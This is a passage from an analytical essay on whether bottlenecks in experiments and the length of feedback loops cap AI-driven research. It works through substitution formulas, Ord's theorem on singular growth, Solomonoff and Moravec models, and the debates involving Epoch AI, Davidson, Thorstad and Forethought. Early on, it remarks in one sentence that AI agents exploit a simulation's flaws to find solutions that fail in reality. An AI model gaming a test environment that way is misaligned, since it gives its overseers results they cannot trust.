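Simulation can sometimes replace the process. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and relies on computer models and smaller experiments to check that its weapons still work. But it built those models using data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and it's much harder to simulate something that nobody has measured.

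Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter ideas, but not to replace experiments entirely. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's flaws and fail in reality. Old data have limits too. Health records can show that people who take a drug live longer, but not that the drug is the reason.

Even an imperfect filter can save a lot of testing. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works, and a simulation passes every good candidate and one bad candidate in ten. Researchers then need to test about 11 candidates per success instead of 100. If ideas take no time and testing is the slow step, this filter makes discovery about nine times as fast. Filtering does not raise the ceiling when thinking is the slow step.

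### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let T be the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimentation and Y the pace of progress, and set all three to 1 today. Then

Y = [f × E^ρ + (1 − f) × T^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here f is the initial share, or weight, of experiments. The higher ρ is, the more easily thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1 − ρ).

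Now keep experiments fixed at E = 1 and let thinking grow without limit. If ρ is negative, T^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace of progress approaches f^(1/ρ). With f = 0.5, the formula gives these speeds, compared with today's:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
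| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | no limit |

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = E^f × T^(1−f). With f = 0.5 and E = 1, progress is the square root of the amount of thinking, which grows slowly but has no ceiling. There is also no ceiling if ρ is above 0, because enough thinking could then replace experiments entirely.

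The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law. With this value, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / [f/E + (1 − f)/T].

Setting E = 1 and T = k gives 1 / [f + (1 − f)/k], the same speedup formula as before, with experiments as the slow step. Amdahl's law therefore describes research in which every discovery needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of experimentation, one after the other. When ρ is between −1 and 0, more thinking partly makes up for fewer experiments, but never completely.

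The maximum speed also depends on the share of experiments. At ρ = −0.4, it is 316 times today's speed if the share is 0.1, 5.7 times if it is 0.5, and 1.3 times if it is 0.9.

A model without ρ can also rule out a ceiling by assumption. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into finding questions, finding ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and define scientific productivity as the product of the four stages' productivities. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the total. But under their definition, doubling productivity in finding ideas doubles the total even if testing does not improve. Unless something limits the individual productivities, the total has no ceiling, just as when ρ is 0.

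### Epoch AI and Davidson on AI research

The value of ρ matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no extra hardware. The amount of thinking would grow enormously while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed. If ρ is well below 0, that limit on experiments could stall the explosion early.

Epoch AI considers this likely. It said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a ρ this low would stop a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

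Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He could not tell how Epoch AI had arrived at its tenfold figure. He calculated, using a share of 0.5, that a ρ of −0.4 would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed.

Several of his objections concern the use of evidence from factories:

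- The estimates usually come from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, but a software explosion could increase the amount of thinking by factors of thousands or millions.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all researchers at a company were as good as its best one.
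- They mostly cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has trouble using them at first but can later reorganise, so long-run values of ρ tend to be closer to 0. Davidson thinks that fast AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust −0.4 as an estimate for AI research, but they don't show what the right value is. Davidson bases his own range largely on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible. He acknowledges that someone who believes in a strong bottleneck could accept a maximum that low.

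His most important objection is that the number of experiments can grow even when computing power is fixed. If better software lets researchers train the same model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments. In the formula, E then rises along with T. If both double, progress doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears.

This works only if small experiments are informative enough. A sceptic could say that progress depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which better software does not increase. Davidson answers that companies could run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the biggest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power. If such large experiments were the bottleneck, AI progress should have slowed.

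A reader of the essay objected that both sides assume a starting point when they use the formula. In the 13 years to 2025, the computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, but the amount of human research grew by only three or four. Suppose that thinking and experiments had equal shares at the beginning and that ρ was −0.4 throughout. If the ratio of computing power to thinking then rose 10,000-fold, the share of experiments would have fallen to about 2.5%. Extra thinking could now make progress up to about 10,000 times as fast, rather than six. The same ρ gives very different ceilings depending on when the two shares were equal, and nobody has measured the shares.

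Observed progress doesn't settle the question yet. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, a speedup compatible with every row of the table. The values of ρ give clearly different results only after a much larger increase in thinking. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 10% and 40%. He defines this as software improvements, made within a year and without more hardware, that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

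Whatever the answer is for AI research, it may not apply to medicine. Better software can make experiments on software cheaper, but it does not make cells divide faster or provide more patients for a trial. Medical researchers would have to rely on better-chosen experiments and better simulations, and they would still have to wait to see how patients respond to drugs like rentosertib.

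## What kinds of growth a ceiling allows

How fast capability, A, grows depends on both the rate of discovery and how each discovery changes A, so a ceiling on the rate does not by itself determine A's growth.

### Discoveries that add and discoveries that multiply

A zoologist who describes a new beetle adds one to the number of known species, however many there already are. An engineer who finds a way to run programs 1% faster adds more operations per second to a fast computer than to a slow one. At a constant rate of discovery, discoveries that add a fixed amount produce linear growth, while those that add a fixed percentage produce exponential growth.

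The table shows how far A would rise in one year from a starting value of 1.

| Ceiling | Discoveries per year | A after a year if each adds 0.01 | A after a year if each raises A by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a fortnight | 26 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| One a week | 52 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| One a day | 365 | 4.65 | 38 |
| One an hour | 8,760 | 88.6 | about 7 × 10^37 |

The rate of discovery never rises above any of the four ceilings. But at one discovery an hour, multiplying discoveries would make growth so fast that some other limit would have to stop it within months.

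In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec explained why the effects of discoveries about computers might multiply. A new sorting method might need half the computation, a new chip layout might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates in the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as fast. If a fixed number of people make such discoveries at a steady pace, computer speed rises exponentially, which is how Moravec accounted for Moore's law. But he thought this was too optimistic as a general rule, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect.

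Whether a discovery adds or multiplies can also depend on the scale. For example, an improvement that adds a fixed number of Elo points to a chess program's rating multiplies its odds of winning. Saying that a ceiling makes growth linear therefore means little without specifying what A measures.

Growth at a ceiling can even be super-exponential if discoveries become more valuable. Suppose a field makes one discovery a week, and the first raises A by 1%, the second by 2%, the third by 3% and so on. A grows about 140,000-fold in the first year and about ten-trillion-fold in the second, although the field makes 52 discoveries in each year.

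### The usual equations

Most mathematical models of runaway growth leave out individual discoveries and treat progress as smooth. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here dA/dt is how fast A rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability doesn't speed up progress and growth is linear. If r is 1/2, A grows roughly with the square of time. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, growth is singular.

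For example, suppose r is 2, k is 1, time is measured in years and A starts at 1. The first doubling then takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec worked out when the singularity comes for other values of r. Any r above 1 gives a singularity, but it comes later the closer r is to 1. With k and A as before, it comes after ten years if r is 1.1 and after 100 years if r is 1.01.

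Many recent models of AI progress build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, and the exponent β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of people working on it.

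AI changes this if it can do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs it. The research workforce is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the usual equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, that is, if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 16% less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Ord points out that A measures efficiency here, not intelligence, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not directly describe how clever each AI researcher becomes.

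All these singular models require the rate of discovery to rise without limit. In the example with r = 2, suppose each discovery raises A by 1%. Researchers start by making about 100 discoveries a year, and the rate grows in proportion to A. If the rate cannot exceed one discovery an hour, this ceiling takes effect when A reaches 87, about four days before A would have become infinite. A then doubles every 70 hours and is about 237 on the date when the singularity would have occurred. If each discovery instead added 0.01 to A, the ceiling would take effect when A reached 9.4. A would be about 19 on the same date and would keep rising by about 88 a year.

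In both cases, the ceiling does not affect the curve until shortly before the singular date. Someone who fitted the equation to several months of data would have found an excellent match and no sign of a ceiling.

### The time each round takes

In the smooth equations, any gain in A, however small, immediately speeds up further progress. This is also unrealistic, because a chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before it can help design the next one.

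Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of about that length. The steps are too short for people to notice, and a smooth equation describes the noise well enough. A round of AI development can take months or years, so the steps matter far more.

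Suppose progress follows the same rule as before, with r = 2, but researchers can only use their gains at the end of each month. After 12 months, when the smooth equation gives infinity, A is 6.9, and after 18 months it is about 5.9 million. A keeps growing very fast, but it is finite at the end of every month because a finite number of rounds have each added a finite amount.

The same holds for any rule that turns one finite value into another. If each round adds e^A, the values soon become too large to write out, but growth is still not singular. Ord compares this to compound interest, where paying interest daily instead of continuously costs a bank's customers very little. With super-exponential growth, the same change from continuous to discrete steps can reduce an infinite value to 6.9.

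### When growth in rounds is singular

Rounds need not all take the same time, since better systems may finish them faster. Ord therefore keeps track of two things, the gain in A from each round and the loop time, which he calls generation time. He proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The loop times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

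If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. Both conditions are therefore necessary. They are also sufficient together, because infinitely many rounds then finish within a finite time, and their gains raise A past every finite level.

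Growth that far exceeds one condition still isn't singular if it fails the other. In one of Ord's examples, the loop times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. But the loop times add up to more than any finite number of years, so this growth is not singular.

In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds 1/n to A. All the rounds together now take about 101 years, while the total gain has no limit, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time. But the first million rounds take 13 or 14 years and add only about 14 to A, and one hour before the singular date A has risen by only about 1,370. A singular curve can therefore grow far more slowly than one that never becomes infinite.

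Any minimum loop time rules out singular growth. If every round takes at least a month, no more than 12 can finish in a year. A fixed idea time (g) would matter most here. If each round needs at least one new idea, and the people or machines looking for it can only start once the previous round is over, then no round can be shorter than g. Extra minds could raise the ceiling on the number of discoveries by finding more ideas in each round, but they could not make the loop time shorter than g.

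The loop time and the doubling time of A are different quantities. A round that takes two seconds and quadruples A has the same doubling time as a round that takes one second and doubles it. If every round takes a month but each multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the loop time stays at a month. Growth is then super-exponential but not singular.

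### Solomonoff's case with a minimum loop time

The best-known example of a shrinking loop time is based on the work of Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. The rounds take two years, one year, half a year and so on, adding up to four years. In Ord's version, each round doubles computing speed. The table compares this version with a case in which no round can take less than one month.

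| Round | Computing speed afterwards | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.81 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes short of 48 | 61.5 |

The two cases are identical for nearly four years. After that, the speed in the second case doubles every month, which means it grows about 4,100-fold each year. On the date of the singularity it is 64 times the original speed, and after ten years it is about 3 × 10^23 times the original speed.

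The total time can be finite even if the loop times don't halve with each round. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that it is enough for machines of the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If the machines are only n times as fast, the first thousand rounds take 15 years, the first million take 29, and the total grows without limit.

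Solomonoff's own model was smooth. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he started from the moment when AI systems would equal the whole community of computer scientists. The cost of computing had been halving every four years, and he assumed a community twice as large would halve it twice as often. A steady budget would then buy ever more AI researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. The community would become infinitely large after roughly 5, 11 or 21 years, depending on whether the yearly budget could initially buy AI systems equal to 100%, 10% or 1% of the human community.

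Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling steadily. They had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought a hundredfold increase within 11 years very likely. Ord adds that each doubling of chip performance has needed more labour and money than the last, and that a new generation of chips takes time to produce.

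### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The usual equation jumps straight from exponential to singular growth as soon as r rises above 1. Moravec looked for something in between and tried

dA/dt = A × (1 + ln A),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 1, A is about 5.6 at time 1, about 600 at time 2, 190 million at time 3 and 2 × 10^23 at time 4. This is double-exponential growth, in which the number of digits in A itself grows exponentially. It overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. If the bracket is squared, however, the singularity comes back, at time 1.

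Kurzweil favoured an equation of this kind. Sandberg quotes his argument that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but becomes only slightly more valuable to each. The value of the whole network therefore grows as the number of users multiplied by the logarithm of that number. Ord notes that although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he found it hard to believe that a finite world could contain infinite knowledge, and thought long-run data already showed a double exponential.

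An earlier model of Kurzweil's produces the same curve in a different way. In it, better technology produces more knowledge, which in turn improves technology, while the resources available for computing grow exponentially. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a fixed exponential rate. If more knowledge also increased them by making the economy richer, the model would have a singularity after all.

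In smooth models, double-exponential growth seems to need a finely balanced equation. Ord shows that it doesn't need this balance when the feedback loop runs in rounds of fixed length. If the gains grow faster than in proportion to A, growth is super-exponential but never singular. He regards this as the default outcome for a powerful feedback loop, and singular growth as the special case, because singular growth needs loop times that shrink towards zero fast enough.

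This also limits what anyone can learn from measurements. Both conditions for a singularity concern infinitely many future rounds, so no finite record can show whether they hold. If each doubling of AI capability were found to more than double the speed of progress, Ord would count that as limited evidence that a singularity is coming. He would also want to know how far and how quickly the loop time can fall.

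### Loops lasting seconds, months and decades

AI systems can help improve AI in several ways, and some of these feedback loops take far longer than others. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, takes months to produce better models. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades.

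Each of the shortest loops changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord therefore expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, even though they look the most explosive. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold still uses the same model. He also expects that AI can shorten the longer loops a great deal, but only down to some minimum length. Both expectations are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit what engineers know about building chips and training models.

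If the loop time settles at a minimum and each round raises A by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord considers this quite plausible. If it happens, he suggests, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research and A grows exponentially at its familiar pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work. The loop time falls towards machine speeds and growth is super-exponential.
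- In phase 2, the loop time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

He adds that the phases could look different if the gains from each round followed a different rule. The Solomonoff table with a one-month minimum shows phases 1 and 2.

A minimum loop time may also explain why world population stopped following a hyperbola. The physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the old assumption that population growth depends on the square of the number of people, but took into account that people can't reproduce arbitrarily fast. Sandberg reports that this removes the singularity and that the model predicts the curve would start to level off around 2000. This is close to Ord's mechanism, because human generations are a loop with a minimum length.

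Economic history gives some support to the idea that one exponential phase can give way to a faster one. Hanson examined estimates of world output over the past two million years. According to Sandberg, a few successive exponentials fit these estimates better than a hyperbola does. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. But the estimates for most of those two million years are very rough, and three phases are too few to establish a pattern.

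### Limits on speed and limits on level

The last of the four phases depends on a different kind of limit from the one before it. A minimum loop time limits how fast A can rise. It doesn't limit how high A can get. There are three cases:

- If A has a maximum level, the curve flattens out as it approaches that level. It may rise extremely fast before then.
- If A has a maximum increase per year, the curve approaches a sloping straight line and keeps rising forever.
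- If A has a maximum percentage increase per year, the curve approaches an exponential, which also has no highest point.

If the rate of discovery has a ceiling, A grows at most linearly when each discovery adds at most a fixed amount (the second case), and at most exponentially when each adds at most a fixed percentage (the third). A ceiling alone never makes A level off (the first case). That would also require discoveries to stop, or their value to shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them would add only a finite amount.

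A maximum level could exist for many reasons. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord lists several limits that might apply sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm, and the available training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these limits, so he warns against assuming that its end product would be close to omniscient.

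Useful discoveries might run out. Sandberg describes a model in which there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, and each becomes harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge then follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and levelling off at the end. The speed of light also limits growth that depends on physical resources. The volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.

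The choice of scale matters less for identifying singular growth than for distinguishing linear from exponential growth. If a measure of AI ability, A, becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. People who disagree about whether to use A or log A may therefore disagree about whether progress is exponential or linear, but not about whether it is singular.

### Ideas that arrive at random

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyse a model with no minimum wait between improvements. Improvements arrive at random, like clicks on a Geiger counter, and each multiplies A by some factor greater than 1. The average number per month rises with a power of A, so the average wait gets shorter as A grows.

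The threshold is the same as in the smooth version of Jones's model with AI researchers. If λ is greater than β, A is certain to become infinite in a finite time, and otherwise it never does. Chance affects only the date. For illustration, Li and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 and start with A doubling about every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then puts the singularity at 16.65 months. In the random model, the date depends on the size of the improvements:

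| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average time until A is infinite | Range covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

These are not forecasts, and the λ value of 1.40 is strange. With that value, doubling research labour would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones included λ to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, which would make progress less than twice as fast.

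The result is consistent with Ord's theorem. When each improvement doubles A, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, which add up to 19 months. But Li and colleagues assume that the average wait can shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely.

A ceiling would prevent a singularity here too. Li and colleagues prove that if the average rate at which ideas arrive levels off as A grows, the probability of A becoming infinite in a finite time is zero. This holds even if some ideas come almost instantly, provided the average number per month stays below a fixed level.

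A delay has a similar effect. Li and colleagues also study a smooth model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can speed up research. However short that time is, A never becomes infinite. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, growth eventually becomes double-exponential, with the logarithm of A doubling about every 6.4 months. A could then go from a million to a trillion in 6.4 months, and to a trillion trillion in the next 6.4. They prove that a fixed delay also prevents a singularity when improvements arrive at random, but they have not worked out how fast A grows in that case.

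In the random model, singular growth would also be hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide whether the rate is constant or rising by a known percentage with each improvement. To keep the chance of error at 5%, the observer needs 130 improvements if each raises A by 1%. That takes 6.6 months on average, leaving about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average, leaving less than two months. Real observers know much less and would need longer.

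### Loops that overlap

Ord treats rounds as sequential, but a company continues its research while it trains a new model. He concedes that some feedback loops have no clear generations, which raises a problem for the theorem. Suppose a company starts a new model every month and each takes a year to build. If the loop time is the gap between finished models, it is one month, and it could shrink towards zero as the company ran more projects at once. The loop times might then add up to a finite total even though no model took less than a year.

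But overlap alone can't produce a singularity. If every improvement takes at least a year to start helping researchers, then all of this year's research relies on improvements made before the year began. Those improvements are finite, so this year's research adds a finite amount to A. The same is true of every later year, however many projects are running. Li and colleagues use this step-by-step argument to prove their result about delays. Ord finds the same behaviour in a smooth model, where the speed of progress depends on the level of A some time earlier. A fixed delay prevents singular growth, and a delay that shrinks towards zero fast enough permits it. The relevant loop time is therefore the time an improvement needs to affect further research, not the gap between one release and the next.

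Loops of different lengths are a more serious problem for the argument, which works only if every route by which an improvement can speed up research has a minimum delay. Li and colleagues caution that their proof does not cover a system with an additional feedback channel that acts instantly, and they leave open how random improvements in software and hardware would behave when each speeds up the other. If one fast loop could keep getting shorter and raise A without limit by itself, slow loops elsewhere would not prevent a singularity. Ord's case against this depends on his expectation that fast loops soon run out of improvements, which he supports with an example but no data.

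No physical process is instantaneous, so every loop has a minimum length, but a very short minimum would make little practical difference. If a loop took one second and each round raised A by 1%, A would double every 70 seconds until it reached a maximum. The length that matters for forecasting is that of the shortest loop that can keep improving AI for many rounds. Outsiders know little about this length. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current loop times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

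## Which singularity claims a ceiling would defeat

### Infinite growth at a finite date

A ceiling on the rate of discovery rules out a singularity in the strict sense, in which some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Only finitely many discoveries can then happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is always finite. This holds however high the ceiling is, and even if each discovery is worth more than the last. But the ceiling has to cover every kind of discovery that could raise capability, since a limit on drug trials wouldn't stop software from improving.

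Removing the infinity from a forecast may otherwise change it very little. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the figures for a model by Nick Bostrom in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit an equation in which the first four doublings take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes less than a month. If no doubling could take less than a month, intelligence would never become infinite, but it would still grow a thousandfold in about 22.5 months.

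### A rapid rise in machine ability

Whether a ceiling prevents an intelligence explosion (the moderate meaning of "singularity") depends on how high the ceiling is and how much each discovery adds. Thorstad quotes singularity advocates who want a machine at least 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. The table shows how long A would take to grow from 1 to 1,000 if discoveries always arrived at the maximum rate.

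| Ceiling | Each discovery adds 0.01 | Each raises A by 0.1% | Each raises A by 1% | Each raises A by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a fortnight | 3,800 years | 266 years | 27 years | 2.8 years |
| One a day | 274 years | 19 years | 1.9 years | 10 weeks |
| One an hour | 11 years | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |

Almost everybody would call a thousandfold rise in 29 days an explosion, but nobody would if it took 266 years. Anyone who argues that a ceiling rules out an explosion therefore needs to estimate both the size of the rise and how long it would take.

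Karpathy's agent found ten improvements a day, worth about half a percent each. At that pace, training would become a thousand times as fast in less than five months. I doubt anyone expects this, because returns would diminish as the easy improvements ran out. The ceiling on how many experiments the agent can run would not prevent that speedup.

### Change too fast for people

A ceiling defeats the loose meaning of the singularity only if it is close to the pace people can keep up with. If machines could at most double the present rate of discovery, people might well adapt. But if they could raise it a hundredfold, each year could bring as many discoveries as a century would at today's rate.

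Change may already be too fast for some institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier, AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law that took four years to pass would have begun as a response to a very different technology.

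A ceiling also doesn't affect the other reason people might lose track, which is that machines may become too clever to predict.

### Thorstad's five premises

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the moderate meaning. In this version, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate, and keeps doing so until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects only to the assumption about growth, and gives five reasons:

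1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Many things grow fast for a while and then slow down, as world population did, so anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence for it.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. A machine may be better at fishing, but it has to fish in the same pond.
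3. Growth runs into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints. Chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
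5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Only the third premise is about a ceiling on speed. It applies Amdahl's law again, with a tenth of the work staying slow. The fourth is mainly about how high A can get with a given technology, though it can also limit speed while engineers look for a way around the obstacle. The second and fifth are about diminishing returns, where each step takes more effort or brings less benefit. Returns can diminish without there being a maximum speed. The first sets a standard of proof that applies whatever might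 slow growth.

Thorstad writes in his summary that a single bottleneck "would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion", but his argument supports only a weaker claim. In his example, the process ends up ten times as fast, and AI research at that speed would make a decade of progress in a year.

Diminishing returns are a better argument against *sustained* acceleration, but whether growth accelerates depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In Jones's model with AI researchers, this requires λ to be greater than β. Thorstad shows that the difficulty increases, but most of his opponents accept this, and he notes that some of them already include it in their models. He doesn't show that it increases fast enough to cancel the gain from extra researchers.

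The fifth premise depends partly on the choice of scale, as the Elo example shows. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and a chess program's odds of winning might be one. He could fairly reply that better odds at chess don't make a machine better at designing machines.

I think Thorstad is more successful when he responds to the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped create the computer and an average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model assumes that machines get easier to improve as they get more intelligent, and he supports this by supposing that a constant research effort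 doubles their capacity every 18 months. But the effort was not constant, since the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold.

### A weaker singularity

Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which requires less extreme assumptions about growth. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments, less vulnerable to the usual objections, and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but takes seriously the idea that self-improvement could quickly give AI systems abilities that matter for safety.

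Thorstad's paper came out before this reply, but he partly concedes its point. He writes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A thousandfold improvement in AI software might be a jump of that size or a far larger one, depending on how much ability it brings.

He would probably disagree that the weak version is nearly as worrying. He thinks that anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion has three more things to justify. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to explain how one system could dominate the world. If the AI is less powerful, someone has to explain how it could do so much damage. And if the danger is distant, it is harder to justify acting now. This last problem has become less serious since 2024, because AI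 companies now treat self-improving AI as a problem for the next few years, but the other two remain.

Davidson and Kirk-Giannini also defend the strong version, with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Whether it would occur depends largely on whether twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much useful research, which is doubtful as long as the copies keep having similar ideas.

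### How big and how fast

Forethought has estimated how large a software intelligence explosion might be. Its model starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The amount of thinking therefore rises 900-fold, while computing power stays fixed. Three quantities largely determine what happens next:

- Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
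- Progress then either accelerates or slows down. Forethought puts the chance that it accelerates, at least at first, at about 60%.
- Software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

The model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Forethought thinks thirty years of progress in one would take a major change in how AI works or an implausibly large gain in efficiency. Forethought stresses that many of the inputs are guesses, especially the distance to the limits, and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

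In this model, the limit on software efficiency slows progress long before software reaches it. The model's measure of the returns to research starts at 1.2 in the median case and falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, reaching zero at the limit. Progress accelerates only while this measure is above 1. If the limit is a factor of 10^10 away, or about 33 doublings, the measure drops below 1 after six doublings, when software is 64 times as efficient as at the start, and progress soon begins to slow.

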